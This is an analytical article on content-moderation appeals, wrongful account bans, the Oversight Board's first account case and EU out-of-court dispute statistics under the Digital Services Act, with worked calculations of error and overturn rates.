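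The services with the fewest appeals don't always have the highest reversal rates, though one might expect them to if only people with strong cases complain. Google Shopping fits the expected pattern, but Snapchat doesn't, and the App Store doesn't fit it well. In the first half of 2026, App Store users filed 828 complaints about removals or reduced visibility, roughly one for every 9,800 removals. Apple changed its decision fully or partly in 32% of them, a lower rate than TikTok's.

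The App Store's low number of appeals may partly reflect what Apple removes. By PPC Land's count, scams and fraud accounted for 98.9% of Apple's measures, and a fraudster can often open a new account more easily than win an appeal. But the same statistics also include any honest developers caught up in a fraud sweep.

Timing may discourage appeals too. Trujillo and colleagues found that on Pinterest, where users save images to boards, the median removal came 372 days after the user had posted the item. The six months for a complaint start with the platform's notice, so these users still have time to appeal, but they may not care enough about an image they saved more than a year ago.

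People seem more likely to appeal when they have money at stake. Advertisers filed 78% of the complaints YouTube received in the first half of 2025, and many creators who appeal have advertising income at stake. Someone whose holiday video for a few friends is wrongly removed has no financial reason to complain. If platforms learn about their mistakes mainly from appeals, they will hear mostly about the ones that cost someone money.

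### Suspending people who complain too often

Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. The same applies to people who keep filing baseless reports about other users' content.

In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reported 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints and 438 for unfounded reports. YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of the suspensions for complaints. Maynard concludes that platforms suspend far more people for unfounded appeals than for unfounded reports.

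That conclusion may be wrong about the number of people. In its report for the previous half-year, Google stated that YouTube did not restrict users' ability to complain. The 114,362 suspensions it reported for advertisements on YouTube were appeals that it had suspended or left unprocessed. If the 1.52 million also counts appeals, far fewer advertisers could have produced it by filing repeatedly. The increase would then fit the surge of failed complaints that lowered YouTube's reversal rate.

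Google Shopping suspended users 40,355 times in the first half of 2025 and granted 73% of the complaints it decided. Most of these users may well have been spammers. However, a merchant with thousands of products has more decisions to contest than someone with one video, so the number of complaints alone is weak evidence of abuse. To identify a merchant who is often wronged, Google would need to check how many of their earlier complaints had succeeded.

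### An experiment with a longer appeal form

A platform can also reduce the number of hopeless appeals by asking appellants for a little more effort. Atreja, Im, Resnick and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AppealMod*, working with the volunteer moderators of a Reddit community of more than 29 million members. The appeals came from people the moderators had banned. Over four months, the researchers randomly assigned these people to one of two processes.

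In the ordinary process, appeals went straight to the moderators. In the other process, a program first asked the user for more information, and the moderators saw the appeal only if the user supplied it. Most users gave up at this point, so the moderators saw only 30% of the appeals in this group, and less than 10% of those written in abusive language. They still granted about as many appeals as in the ordinary process.

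This suggests that the people who dropped out mostly had weak cases. Users were assigned to the two processes at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the result. But equal totals don't prove that every deserving user persisted. For example, the extra questions might have led two users who would have won to give up, while helping two others explain themselves and win, which would leave the total unchanged.

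It is also unclear how well the result applies to a large company. The moderators in the experiment were volunteers who wanted to talk to users directly, and the experiment relied only on their judgement of which appeals deserved to succeed. On a platform with users in dozens of languages, a longer form could deter people who read its language poorly, even those with strong cases.

The design avoids one weakness the European Commission alleges in Meta's system, because the added step gives the user a chance to explain. It would also raise a platform's reversal rate even if its original decisions stayed the same. In the Reddit experiment, the rate would more than triple if the same number of successes came from 30 appeals rather than 100.

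### Content ID, where the claimant reviews the dispute

Copyright disputes on YouTube work differently, because a third party, the copyright owner, can keep control of the decision. Content ID, YouTube's matching system, compares each upload with audio and video files supplied by copyright owners. If it finds a match, it automatically makes a claim for the owner. Depending on the owner's settings, the claim can block the video in some or all countries, give the owner a share of its advertising income, or only let the owner see its viewing figures. Only copyright owners who meet YouTube's criteria can use the system.

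Suppose a music teacher uploads a lesson with eight seconds of a pop song, and a record company makes a copyright claim on the video. If she disputes the claim, the record company reviews the dispute and has 30 days to reply. It can release the claim or uphold it, and if it does nothing, the claim expires. If it upholds the claim, she can appeal, but the company reviews the appeal too. To reject the appeal, it has to file a formal removal request, which can put a copyright strike on her channel. She can respond with a legal counter-notification, and the company then generally has to go to court to keep the video down.

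Even if copyright law permits the teacher to use the eight seconds, she might give up early because she risks a strike and the record company risks much less. A dispute that ends in the claimant's favour may therefore show only that the claimant was more willing to continue. A claim that expires doesn't establish who was right either, because the claimant may have conceded or never looked at the dispute.

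YouTube's first *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) covered the first half of 2021, when Content ID made about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them, and 60% of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour, or about 2.2 million claims (roughly 0.3% of the total). As with other appeals, the figure leaves out mistakes that nobody disputed. Many claims only redirect advertising income, and an uploader who earns nothing from a video may not notice or mind.

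YouTube's reversal rate under the DSA excludes some copyright cases. Google puts cases where it acts as a neutral intermediary between the claimant and the uploader in a category called "decision omitted", along with withdrawn complaints and several other kinds of case. That category contained 40,181 outcomes for YouTube content in the first half of 2025. A faulty match is at least partly Google's mistake, because Google's software found the match and applied the restriction, though treating Google as neutral makes sense when two parties disagree about who owns a song.

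### What happened when YouTube's reviewers went home

In the spring of 2020, YouTube switched to moderating with software almost overnight, one of the few times a large platform has changed its moderation so quickly. Removals and appeals both roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, but reinstatements roughly quadrupled, from about 41,000 to 161,000.

A removal was therefore about twice as likely to end in reinstatement. If users whose content was wrongly removed were as likely to appeal as before, and reviewers applied the same standard, the share of removals that were wrong also roughly doubled.

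Because most removals without human review no longer carried a strike, users who had broken the rules had less reason to appeal. That would raise the reversal rate even if the software was at least as accurate as people. Innocent users also had less reason to appeal, and if some did not appeal as a result, reinstatements understate the increase in the error rate.

It was also not a clean test of software against human reviewers, because YouTube had lowered its software's threshold for removal, choosing to take down more borderline videos while its staff were away. That September, YouTube told the *Financial Times* that it was bringing back more human reviewers.

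Some platforms now routinely remove posts without human review, which was an emergency measure in 2020. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU for breaking its rules, and software made 94.1% of these removals, or about 98 million, without human review, Social Media Today reported. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU at the time, 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024, although it had added 64 since the previous report.

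The growth in removals is harder to measure, because TikTok's figure of 27.8 million for the first half of 2025 excluded comments. The automated share has barely changed since the second half of 2025, when it was 93.8%. The software is now far more capable than YouTube's was in 2020, so error rates from spring 2020 don't indicate current ones.

### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

Platforms rarely volunteer that a large share of their removals may be wrong, but Meta did so in January 2025. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, which announced looser moderation, its policy chief Joel Kaplan wrote that Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that "one to two out of every 10" of these removals may have been mistakes.

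Kaplan gave no method for this estimate, and he had a reason to make the problem sound large because he was arguing for a change of policy. But the admission was also embarrassing for Meta, which had spent years defending its systems. Meta's later figures suggest that he was not far off. They are consistent with error rates of up to 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and up to about 9% and 8% by mid-2026.

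If all these figures measure the same thing, the share of removals that were mistaken has fallen, perhaps by about half if the true rate in late 2024 was near the top of Kaplan's range. Better software could have contributed, but Meta also changed what it removed. It stopped using software to search for less serious violations unless a user had reported the post, and it required more confidence before its systems took a post down. Both changes would probably reduce wrongful removals even if the software had not improved at telling an insult from a joke.

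Meta rewrote some of its rules at the same time, allowing certain posts about immigration and gender that it used to remove. A removal that was correct under the old rules could be a mistake under the new ones, so the two sets of figures are based on different standards.

Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, while bullying and violent content on Facebook rose slightly. Facebook later reported a recall of 0.52 in the EU, which is also consistent with a system that acts only when it is fairly sure. Without a comparable figure from 2024, however, it is impossible to tell how much recall Facebook lost in reducing mistakes.

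## Account suspensions and bans

A ban takes away a user's whole account, and sometimes access to the appeal form, while a user whose video is removed keeps their other posts and can still log in to complain. Much of what is public about Meta's rules on bans comes from *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a June 2026 ruling by the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta funds to review some of its moderation decisions. It was the Board's first ruling on a ban.

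### Strikes and single violations

For ordinary violations, Meta counts strikes. The first usually brings only a warning, later ones bring restrictions, and Meta disables the account when the total reaches a set threshold. Severe strikes have a separate threshold. Strikes expire after a year, and for most violations Meta doesn't record a strike if the post is more than 90 days old.

Facebook can suspend an account for increasingly long periods. Meta told the Oversight Board that Instagram doesn't suspend accounts temporarily for violations and only blocks users from broadcasting live. Small accounts can't broadcast live anyway, because the feature requires more than 1,000 followers, so their owners can go from a warning to a permanent ban with almost no penalty in between. The Board thinks that temporarily stopping people from posting would do more to change their behaviour.

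Meta can also ban someone for a single violation it considers "egregious", such as posting child sexual exploitation material, threatening serious violence, or some activity involving dangerous drugs or human exploitation. Meta decides these cases individually, using factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board called extremely broad.

For an egregious violation, Meta either disables the account permanently or leaves it to the strike system, with no penalty in between. This is presumably because someone who shares child abuse material should not be on the platform at all. But that reasoning holds only if Meta has the right person and has understood the post correctly, and a rule with no intermediate penalty makes no allowance for doubt about either. Meta does use fixed-term suspensions for public leaders who break its rules during civil unrest, and the Board suggested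 something similar for egregious violations with mitigating circumstances.

Strikes give innocent users some protection, because a ban requires several of them. Suppose a ban takes five strikes and each has a 5% chance of being a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, all five strikes are wrong in only about one ban in 3 million. But at least one is wrong in 23% of bans, and those users lose their accounts too early. Mistakes are also often not independent, because software that mistakes one knife-sharpening video for a weapons advert will probably do the same with the next. When Meta bans someone for a single violation, a single mistake can get an innocent user banned.

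Users who want to know how close they are to a ban have to consult several of Meta's web pages, which contradict each other. According to one page, Meta may stop a user from creating content for 30 days after five strikes, but according to another, this penalty applies after ten.

Someone can also lose an account without posting anything. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account that had a profile but no other content. The picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and the name included a racial slur. After two users reported the account, a human reviewer found that the picture broke Meta's rules, and Meta disabled the account in February 2026. Meta would have removed only the post if the owner had shared the same picture in an ordinary post, but it treated the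 profile picture as a statement of the account's purpose. Meta referred the case to the Board, which announced it on 2 December and invited public comments.

### What a ban takes away

A ban can do more harm than the wrongful removal of a video, because it can cut a person off from customers and friends on the same day. Yassmine Boussihmed, a 26-year-old Dutch woman, lost an account with more than 5,000 followers that she had built for her dress shop, CTV News reported. *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Natalie Martinez, in Illinois, could no longer contact a support group for her daughter's diabetes. The artist Emma Shapiro has started a legal case over the loss of her archive, audience and professional visibility (Dawson, 2026, *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*).

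Some of this damage outlasts the ban. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (roughly, "At the Mercy of Meta's Arbitrary Decisions"), interviewed the founder of PRAZZLE Arts, a Hamburg-based platform for artists. When Meta took down the platform's Instagram page, the work of thousands of people disappeared with it. Festivals that had worked with PRAZZLE began to ask whether it was stable. Some stopped replying, and they might not return even if the page were restored.

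A banned user may also be unable to appeal. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that many users saw a message offering an appeal, but every link required them to log in with the disabled account and then produced an error. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, could open his appeal link, but he found a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any. He had lost access to his two Instagram accounts because his linked Facebook account was banned, and he said Meta's email gave no specific reason for that ban.

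In the EU, the right to complain to the platform also covers account suspensions. If the appeal form required users to log in, most of those who need this right could not use it.

Outside help can be just as hard to get. In a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one page owner said that Meta had classified the page as ineligible for the Board's appeal process. Some users opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to support staff. Several told the Board that they got no meaningful help, and some said Meta then banned the new accounts too, because its rules forbid banned users from opening new ones.

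Users may also lose their data. Many of those who wrote to the Board said they could not download their content after the ban. In TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'*, the woman said that Meta's AI closed her case without letting her appeal. If Meta deletes the data before anyone finds the mistake, a successful appeal can restore the account but not its contents.

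### Bans for alleged child sexual exploitation

From mid-2025, large numbers of users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. One was Natalia, a nurse in a children's intensive care unit in California. On 2 July 2025 she received a notice that her account or activity broke the rules on "child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity", according to a local television report in the AI Incident Database. This accusation is worse than most because users may be afraid to ask for help. David, another banned user, told the BBC he could discuss his ban with strangers on Reddit but found it hard to mention to relatives or colleagues.

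The BBC raised David's case with Meta on 3 July. Within hours, Meta restored his account and apologised that it had "got this wrong", according to a copy of the BBC's report published by the radio station RTC89FM. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that tens of thousands of people around the world had been complaining about mistaken bans for months, and that more than 500 had contacted the BBC.

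In June 2025 Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem with accounts, according to *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*, The Annapurna Express' summary of the BBC's reporting. Meta also restored some accounts after journalists asked about them.

The complaints continued into 2026. Boston 25 News' *'More than devastating'* followed the station's December reports with new cases, including that of a Massachusetts great-grandmother. In February, Knowles looked into four Chicago-area cases in which Meta had accused people of "child endangerment"; some of them had got their pages back. In March, a Viber group for banned users in the Philippines reached its 250-member limit almost immediately, according to a PiunikaWeb reader.

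Hackers caused at least some of the mistaken bans. Athenia Rodney had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years when Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken control of the accounts, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

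When a hacker posts illegal material from someone else's account, the software may identify the material correctly but wrongly attribute it to the account's owner. An auditor who checked only the posts would count the ban as correct. To find this kind of mistake, a reviewer also has to check the account's recent logins, password changes and any report from the owner that someone has taken it over.

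No public figure gives the number of false positives among these bans. The figures that do exist count other things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 | People who had contacted the BBC by August 2025 |
| More than 750 | Public comments that the Oversight Board accepted in its first account case |
| More than 36,000 | Signatures on a petition by August 2025 |
| More than 60,000 | Signatures by July 2026 on a petition for explanations and human review |
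| 635,000 | Accounts that Meta removed over sexualised content involving children, reported in summer 2025 |
| More than 4 million | "Suspicious" accounts that Meta removed automatically in 2025 |

People whom Meta never banned, or banned correctly, can sign the petition, and many wrongly banned people will have heard of neither the petition nor the Board. The OECD's entry *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), whose title seems to offer a rough number, is an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

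The restorations show that some bans were wrong and that Meta's ordinary appeals had not corrected them. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because journalists pick the most convincing cases. The precision figures in Meta's integrity reports don't help either, since they cover removed content rather than disabled accounts.

### The case for acting quickly

If a dangerous account stays open, its owner may contact children or share images of abuse, and copies of those images can survive long after Meta closes the account. Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) reports that the company removed 36 million pieces of content for child exploitation in 2025, in addition to the 4 million suspicious accounts. In India, it removed 160,000 accounts in six months using software that looks for suspicious links to other sites along with other warning signs.

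Meta's systems also miss serious violations. The OECD's *Instagram's AI Fails to Block Child Abuse Ads in India* (2026) reports that a BBC investigation found Instagram had approved paid advertisements promoting child sexual abuse material in India, and that the Indian government summoned the company to explain. Such a failure would put Meta under pressure to lower its threshold for acting, which would lead to more wrongful bans.

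At a precision of 99%, 40,000 of the year's 4 million automatic removals would still be mistakes. Tens of thousands of innocent users could therefore have good reason to complain even if Meta's software was nearly always right. Meta may mean something like this when it denies a widespread problem, but it could settle the matter by publishing the precision of its bans.

The need to act quickly justifies locking an account at once, but it doesn't justify Meta making the ban permanent without a careful check. The owner of a locked account can't use it to reach anyone, so a reviewer can spend a few days on the evidence with little risk to children. An innocent user would lose access for those few days instead of losing the account. Meta also wouldn't have to choose between a permanent ban and a strike before knowing what happened.

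Checking the accounts would take considerable work, but it is feasible. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 4 million accounts, Meta would need about 400 of them working full time. Many of the accounts are probably throwaways, so Meta could start with those that have a long history or whose owners appeal. The work would be distressing for reviewers who had to look at the material itself.

A wrongful ban may also have consequences outside the platform. When Meta learns of apparent child exploitation, it notifies the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish how many disabled accounts they also refer to law enforcement. Without that number, wrongly accused users can't tell whether their fear of a police visit is realistic.

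### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Board's first account case concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Meta banned him permanently in 2025 and then referred the decision to the Board, along with five of his posts. The posts dated from December 2024 to July 2025, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Two showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The others included a sexual insult against her and an anti-gay slur against politicians.

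The Board found the ban justified because the two bullseye posts were credible threats to shoot the journalist. It also found that Meta had failed to review either threat promptly. The journalist knew people who worked at Meta and complained to them. After her first complaint, Meta removed the insult and recorded a strike, but it did not identify the threats. It found them and banned the user only after employees escalated her complaints a second time.

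The threats were serious false negatives, because the journalist said the abuse had forced her to take several security measures. The Board pointed out that a victim without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse. Personal connections helped her much as press attention helped David and Rodney. In all three cases, Meta's ordinary channels had failed and someone inside the company had to look again.

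The strike system had not stopped the man either. Meta had restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only prevented him from broadcasting live. He could still publish ordinary posts, including the threats. When Meta's experts finally examined the account, it was just below the threshold for an automatic ban. The Board suspects that reviewers missed the threats partly because Meta lacks specific guidance on egregious safety risks.

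The Board also argued that faster enforcement would have been fairer to the man, because he would have had more chances to understand what he was doing wrong. This argument is weak in his case because he had ignored repeated warnings, but it is much stronger for a user who receives several strikes in one review without having had a chance to change their behavior.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms, and most came from people who had lost accounts. They said they didn't understand Meta's reason or believed it was wrong. Many reported that Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation, while others said strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban. Some wrote that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these experiences anecdotal and could not check hundreds of individual stories, but they were broadly consistent with complaints its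 members had received since 2020.

Until this pilot, the Board could not hear such cases. Board member Suzanne Nossel told WMAR, a Baltimore television station, that the Board had urged Meta for years to let it review account bans. Meta chose to refer a clear case of violent threats, so it was always likely to win on the ban itself. That choice also meant the Board's first ruling didn't test whether Meta had correctly identified a user as a child abuser, the subject of many of the comments.

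Under the principles in the Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, Meta and other platforms should let users read the reasons for a ban after losing access to the account and explain their side in writing. In the full ruling, the Board adds that an appeal is ineffective if it runs the same information through the same automated process. The Board asks platforms to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation can lead to a ban. Platforms should also publish the total number of banned accounts, with separate figures for strikes and single violations.

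Even those figures would not reveal how many bans were mistaken. That would take a random check of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

### Meta's response and its plans for AI

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban and promised to publish initial responses to what Meta called the Board's recommendations.

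Meta (2026) had already announced changes to user support in March. Its AI support assistant typically responds in under five seconds and can reset passwords, and Meta says it will make it easier to see why a post was removed and how to appeal. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. These changes could help with broken links and unexplained notices, but a wrongly banned user mainly needs someone who can examine the evidence and reverse the decision.

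Support software that can act on accounts creates its own risks. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web. Rodney's case shows how a takeover can lead to a ban for the real owner.

It is unclear how much of the appeal process people still handle. Meta promised that a person would make the final decision, but The Next Web reports that the company is handing appeals to AI. Meta did not answer when Stroebele Romero asked whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals. The Board opened its case in January 2026, so many of the instant refusals users described to it probably came before Meta's promise in March. Later complaints suggest that at least some users still see no sign of a human reviewer.

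One such complaint came from Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March, Meta flagged their accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Given the delay, a person may have read the appeal, but she could not tell from the reply.

Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts said the new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers correctly ban 900 accounts and wrongly ban 100. If "mistakes" means wrongful bans, the new tools would correctly ban 990 and wrongly ban 87 in the same set of accounts. The share of bans that were wrong would fall from 10% to about 8%, but many people would still need a working appeal.

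Roberts also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five of the accounts the *New York Times* asked about. His comparison with human staff therefore doesn't show how much better the new tools are than the ones they replace, and it doesn't explain why the appeals in these cases failed.

Platforms also make mistakes with prominent accounts. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Meta removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that the company blamed technological glitches. In Brazil, Meta wrongly applied its fraud rules to President Lula's advertising accounts during his re-election campaign.

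Meta's cross-check programme can ensure that a person reviews a case before the company acts against an important account. The Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why the No Kings accounts were not in the programme, and that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. Cross-check can protect only the accounts that Meta thinks to include, and a small business that depends on Instagram may need human review as much as a protest movement does.

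### Bans of players and workers

Some wrongful bans are much easier to count. In July 2010 the games company Valve wrongly banned about 12,000 players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* for cheating. Its Steam service had updated game files on players' computers, and the anti-cheat software mistook the resulting mismatch for tampering. Valve lifted the bans and gave the players a free copy of another game. Because one technical fault had caused all the errors, Valve could identify everyone affected without waiting for appeals. If Meta's software misclassifies thousands of different family photographs, those errors may not share a trace that Meta can search for.

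People who find work through an app can lose their income when the company closes their account. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate such a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The DSA protects social media users less, because it requires human involvement only when someone complains. A shop owner who gets all her customers through Instagram may depend on her account as heavily as a courier does, but software can ban her before anyone at Meta has looked at the case.

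## Review by bodies outside the platform

A user whose complaint fails inside the company can still take it to an outside body, which in the EU is usually an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21 of the DSA. By Maynard's count, people submitted 14,989 such disputes against the largest platforms in the second half of 2025, only about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that the platforms decided.

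Many users don't know that these bodies exist. Platforms must mention them when they restrict a post and again when they reject a complaint. But according to ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by ten certified bodies, one platform puts the option behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". In another of the paper's examples, a platform temporarily suspended an account and referred the user only to customer support. The bodies earn fees from disputes, so they also have a financial reason to want clearer notices.

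### How an Article 21 dispute works

Before a body can hear disputes under Article 21, a national regulator has to certify that it is independent, impartial and expert in its field. The European Commission's list gives 10 July 2024 as the certification date of ADROIT, in Malta. Germany's regulator certified its first body, User Rights, a month later, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *DSC certifies first national dispute settlement body for online platforms* (2024). User Rights is a Berlin company that handles disputes over social media. By May 2026, ten certified bodies in eight countries belonged to the ODS Network. They cover different platforms, subjects and languages, and users anywhere in the EU can go to any body that covers their case.

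Suppose the knife restorer in Lyon chooses Appeals Centre Europe, which Ireland's regulator certified. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, and he can fill in its form in French. He pays nothing, because the platform covers the cost. Hungary's body charges a small filing fee, and Austria's would charge a user only for clearly abusing the procedure.

The Appeals Centre first checks whether it can take the case. It judges whether a platform followed its own rules, but does not decide whether content is illegal. It also excludes disputes over impersonation, hacked accounts, copyright and child sexual abuse material. These exclusions presumably shut out many of the people whom Meta wrongly banned over alleged child exploitation, including those with hacked accounts.

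If the case is eligible, the Centre asks the platform for the video. The man may still have the original file, but the certified bodies also want the platform's timestamps and its grounds for the decision. If the platform doesn't send the material within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. For a reported post that is still online, the Centre can instead open the link the user supplied, but it can't do this when the platform has removed the post or closed the account.

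If the material arrives, the Centre's staff compare it with the platform's rules and uphold or overturn the platform's decision. The DSA allows 90 days for a dispute, or 180 if it is highly complex. The Centre took 65 days on average. The platform must deal with the Centre in good faith, but it doesn't have to carry out the Centre's decision.

### Examined cases and default decisions

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Appeals Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March, it had made 10,285 decisions:

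| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after examining the material | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after examining the material | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it examined. With default decisions included, users won 88% of the time. The 88% figure mainly reflects how often platforms failed to send the material.

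Nobody knows what the Centre would have found in the other 7,378 cases. Its overall overturn rate would have been 17% if it had upheld the platforms' decisions in all of them, and 88% if it had overturned them all. Platforms might withhold material when they expect to lose, which would put the true figure near the top of that range. But they may also send nothing because they banned a long-running spam account without relying on any single post, and the Centre might well have upheld many of those bans.

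Across the whole system, platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 show that out-of-court bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 6,641 of them, or 85.5%. Default decisions probably also explain most of this figure. Maynard suggests that users may take stronger cases further, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too generously, but he doesn't mention default decisions.

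Let d be the share of disputes that end in a default decision, and suppose that users win 59% of the rest, as at the Appeals Centre. Users then win this share of all disputes:

d + (1 − d) × 0.59

For the total to reach 85.5%, d has to be about 65%, which is less than the Centre's own 72%. This can't be confirmed because the platforms' reports don't count default decisions separately, but a rate of 85.5% doesn't require outside reviewers to disagree with platforms more often than the Centre did.

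The European Commission reported that the bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Moderation is unlikely to have become so much worse within six months. The Appeals Centre began accepting disputes over suspended accounts in June, and platforms almost never supply the material for those disputes.

### Posts removed, posts left up and accounts

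The overall rate of 59% combines three very different kinds of dispute:

| Dispute | Eligible | Examined | Overturned, of those examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removed the user's content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up content that someone reported | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended the account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

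Disputes over content that platforms left up account for about three-quarters of the examined cases but only 39% of the eligible ones. If the Centre had examined every eligible dispute and overturned each kind at the rate in the table, its overall overturn rate would have been about 49%. However, the suspensions it examined may not be typical, because the platforms determined which ones it could see.

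By subtraction, about 5,000 of the 7,378 default decisions concerned accounts. Including these defaults, users won roughly 98% of account disputes, but the Centre sided with them in only about 35% of the cases it could examine. Because there were so few of those cases, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 27% and 43%. In one case, the Centre upheld the ban of a TikTok user in the Netherlands who had praised throwing a brick into someone's flat.

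The results by policy suggest where platforms are too strict or too lenient. The table shows how many decisions the Appeals Centre overturned out of those it examined.

| Policy | Content removed | Content left up |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 | 0 of 19 |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 | 138 of 183 |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 | 36 of 45 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 | 11 of 18 |
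| Hate speech | 35 of 77 | 1,006 of 1,433 |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 | 29 of 79 |
| Misinformation | 0 of 12 | 96 of 310 |

In disputes over restricted goods, which would include the knife video, all the mistakes the Centre found were removals. Software that looks for weapons or drugs for sale may be flagging the object even when nobody is selling it. Changing the threshold could reduce these mistakes. In disputes over scams and violent content, the Centre often disagreed with platforms both when they removed material and when they left it up, so changing the threshold would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

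The Centre found that platforms had wrongly left up 70% of the reported hate speech it examined. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. These rates can't be used to rank the platforms, because different people reported different posts on each.

Some of the rows are based on very few cases. The 80% for scams left online comes from 45 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 89%. The Centre began accepting disputes about scams in December 2025, and by March 2026 it was receiving more eligible disputes about them than about any other subject, so the next figures should be much more precise.

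### Campaign groups and the Centre's funding

The hate speech figure isn't representative because campaign groups choose which decisions to contest, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. More than 1,000 of the examined disputes came from three organisations. The Appeals Centre overturned 84% of the decisions contested by digiQ, a Slovak group, 67% of those contested by Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium and 64% of those contested by the Polish "NEVER AGAIN" Association. Together, the three groups won 68% of their disputes.

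These groups know platforms' rules well and have little reason to submit weak cases, but they don't account for most of the result. Even if they filed 1,000 of the examined disputes about content left up, the overturn rate for the rest was still about 58%.

Another group, Vigilia Tech, filed hundreds of disputes over racist Instagram posts about a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the posts compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 of the cases it had examined. Because the posts were so alike, these cases may reflect one or two mistakes by the same software rather than 20 independent ones.

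The groups' disputes do show that platforms kept certain kinds of post online after people had reported them. Most of digiQ's disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak that platforms' filters had missed or that nobody had assessed. A motivated group is more useful than a random sample for finding a weakness in moderation in one language, though its disputes don't show how common that weakness is.

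The Centre's links to Meta's Oversight Board could make it lenient towards Meta, but its decisions show no obvious sign of favouritism. It started with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust, which administers the Board that Meta created and funded, according to Tech Policy Press. Its chief executive, Thomas Hughes, was the Board's founding director. The Centre overturned 71% of Instagram's decisions to leave content up, compared with 63% of TikTok's. It also overturned 55% of Facebook's removals, compared with 49% of TikTok's. Differences between the cases could explain these gaps.

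Certified bodies also have an incentive to favour users, because they rely on disputes for their income and users choose which body to go to. A body that often rules for users will attract more disputes, so it could gain by ruling for them too readily. One way to check would be to give several bodies the same sample of posts and compare their decisions.

### Why the platforms don't send the material

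When a user disputes a suspension, the Appeals Centre asks the platform for the last post that led to it. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, even though the user has given all the details that the Centre and the platforms agreed were needed to find it. In other cases they send something of little use, such as the user's profile text.

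Platforms also argue that the DSA does not cover some disputes. Article 20, which determines the scope of Article 21, covers decisions based on "information provided by the recipients". In a standard reply reproduced by the ODS Network, a company, apparently Meta, says that it acted because of the user's *behaviour*, so the body has nothing to review. The Network reports that platforms have used this argument to exclude thousands of cases.

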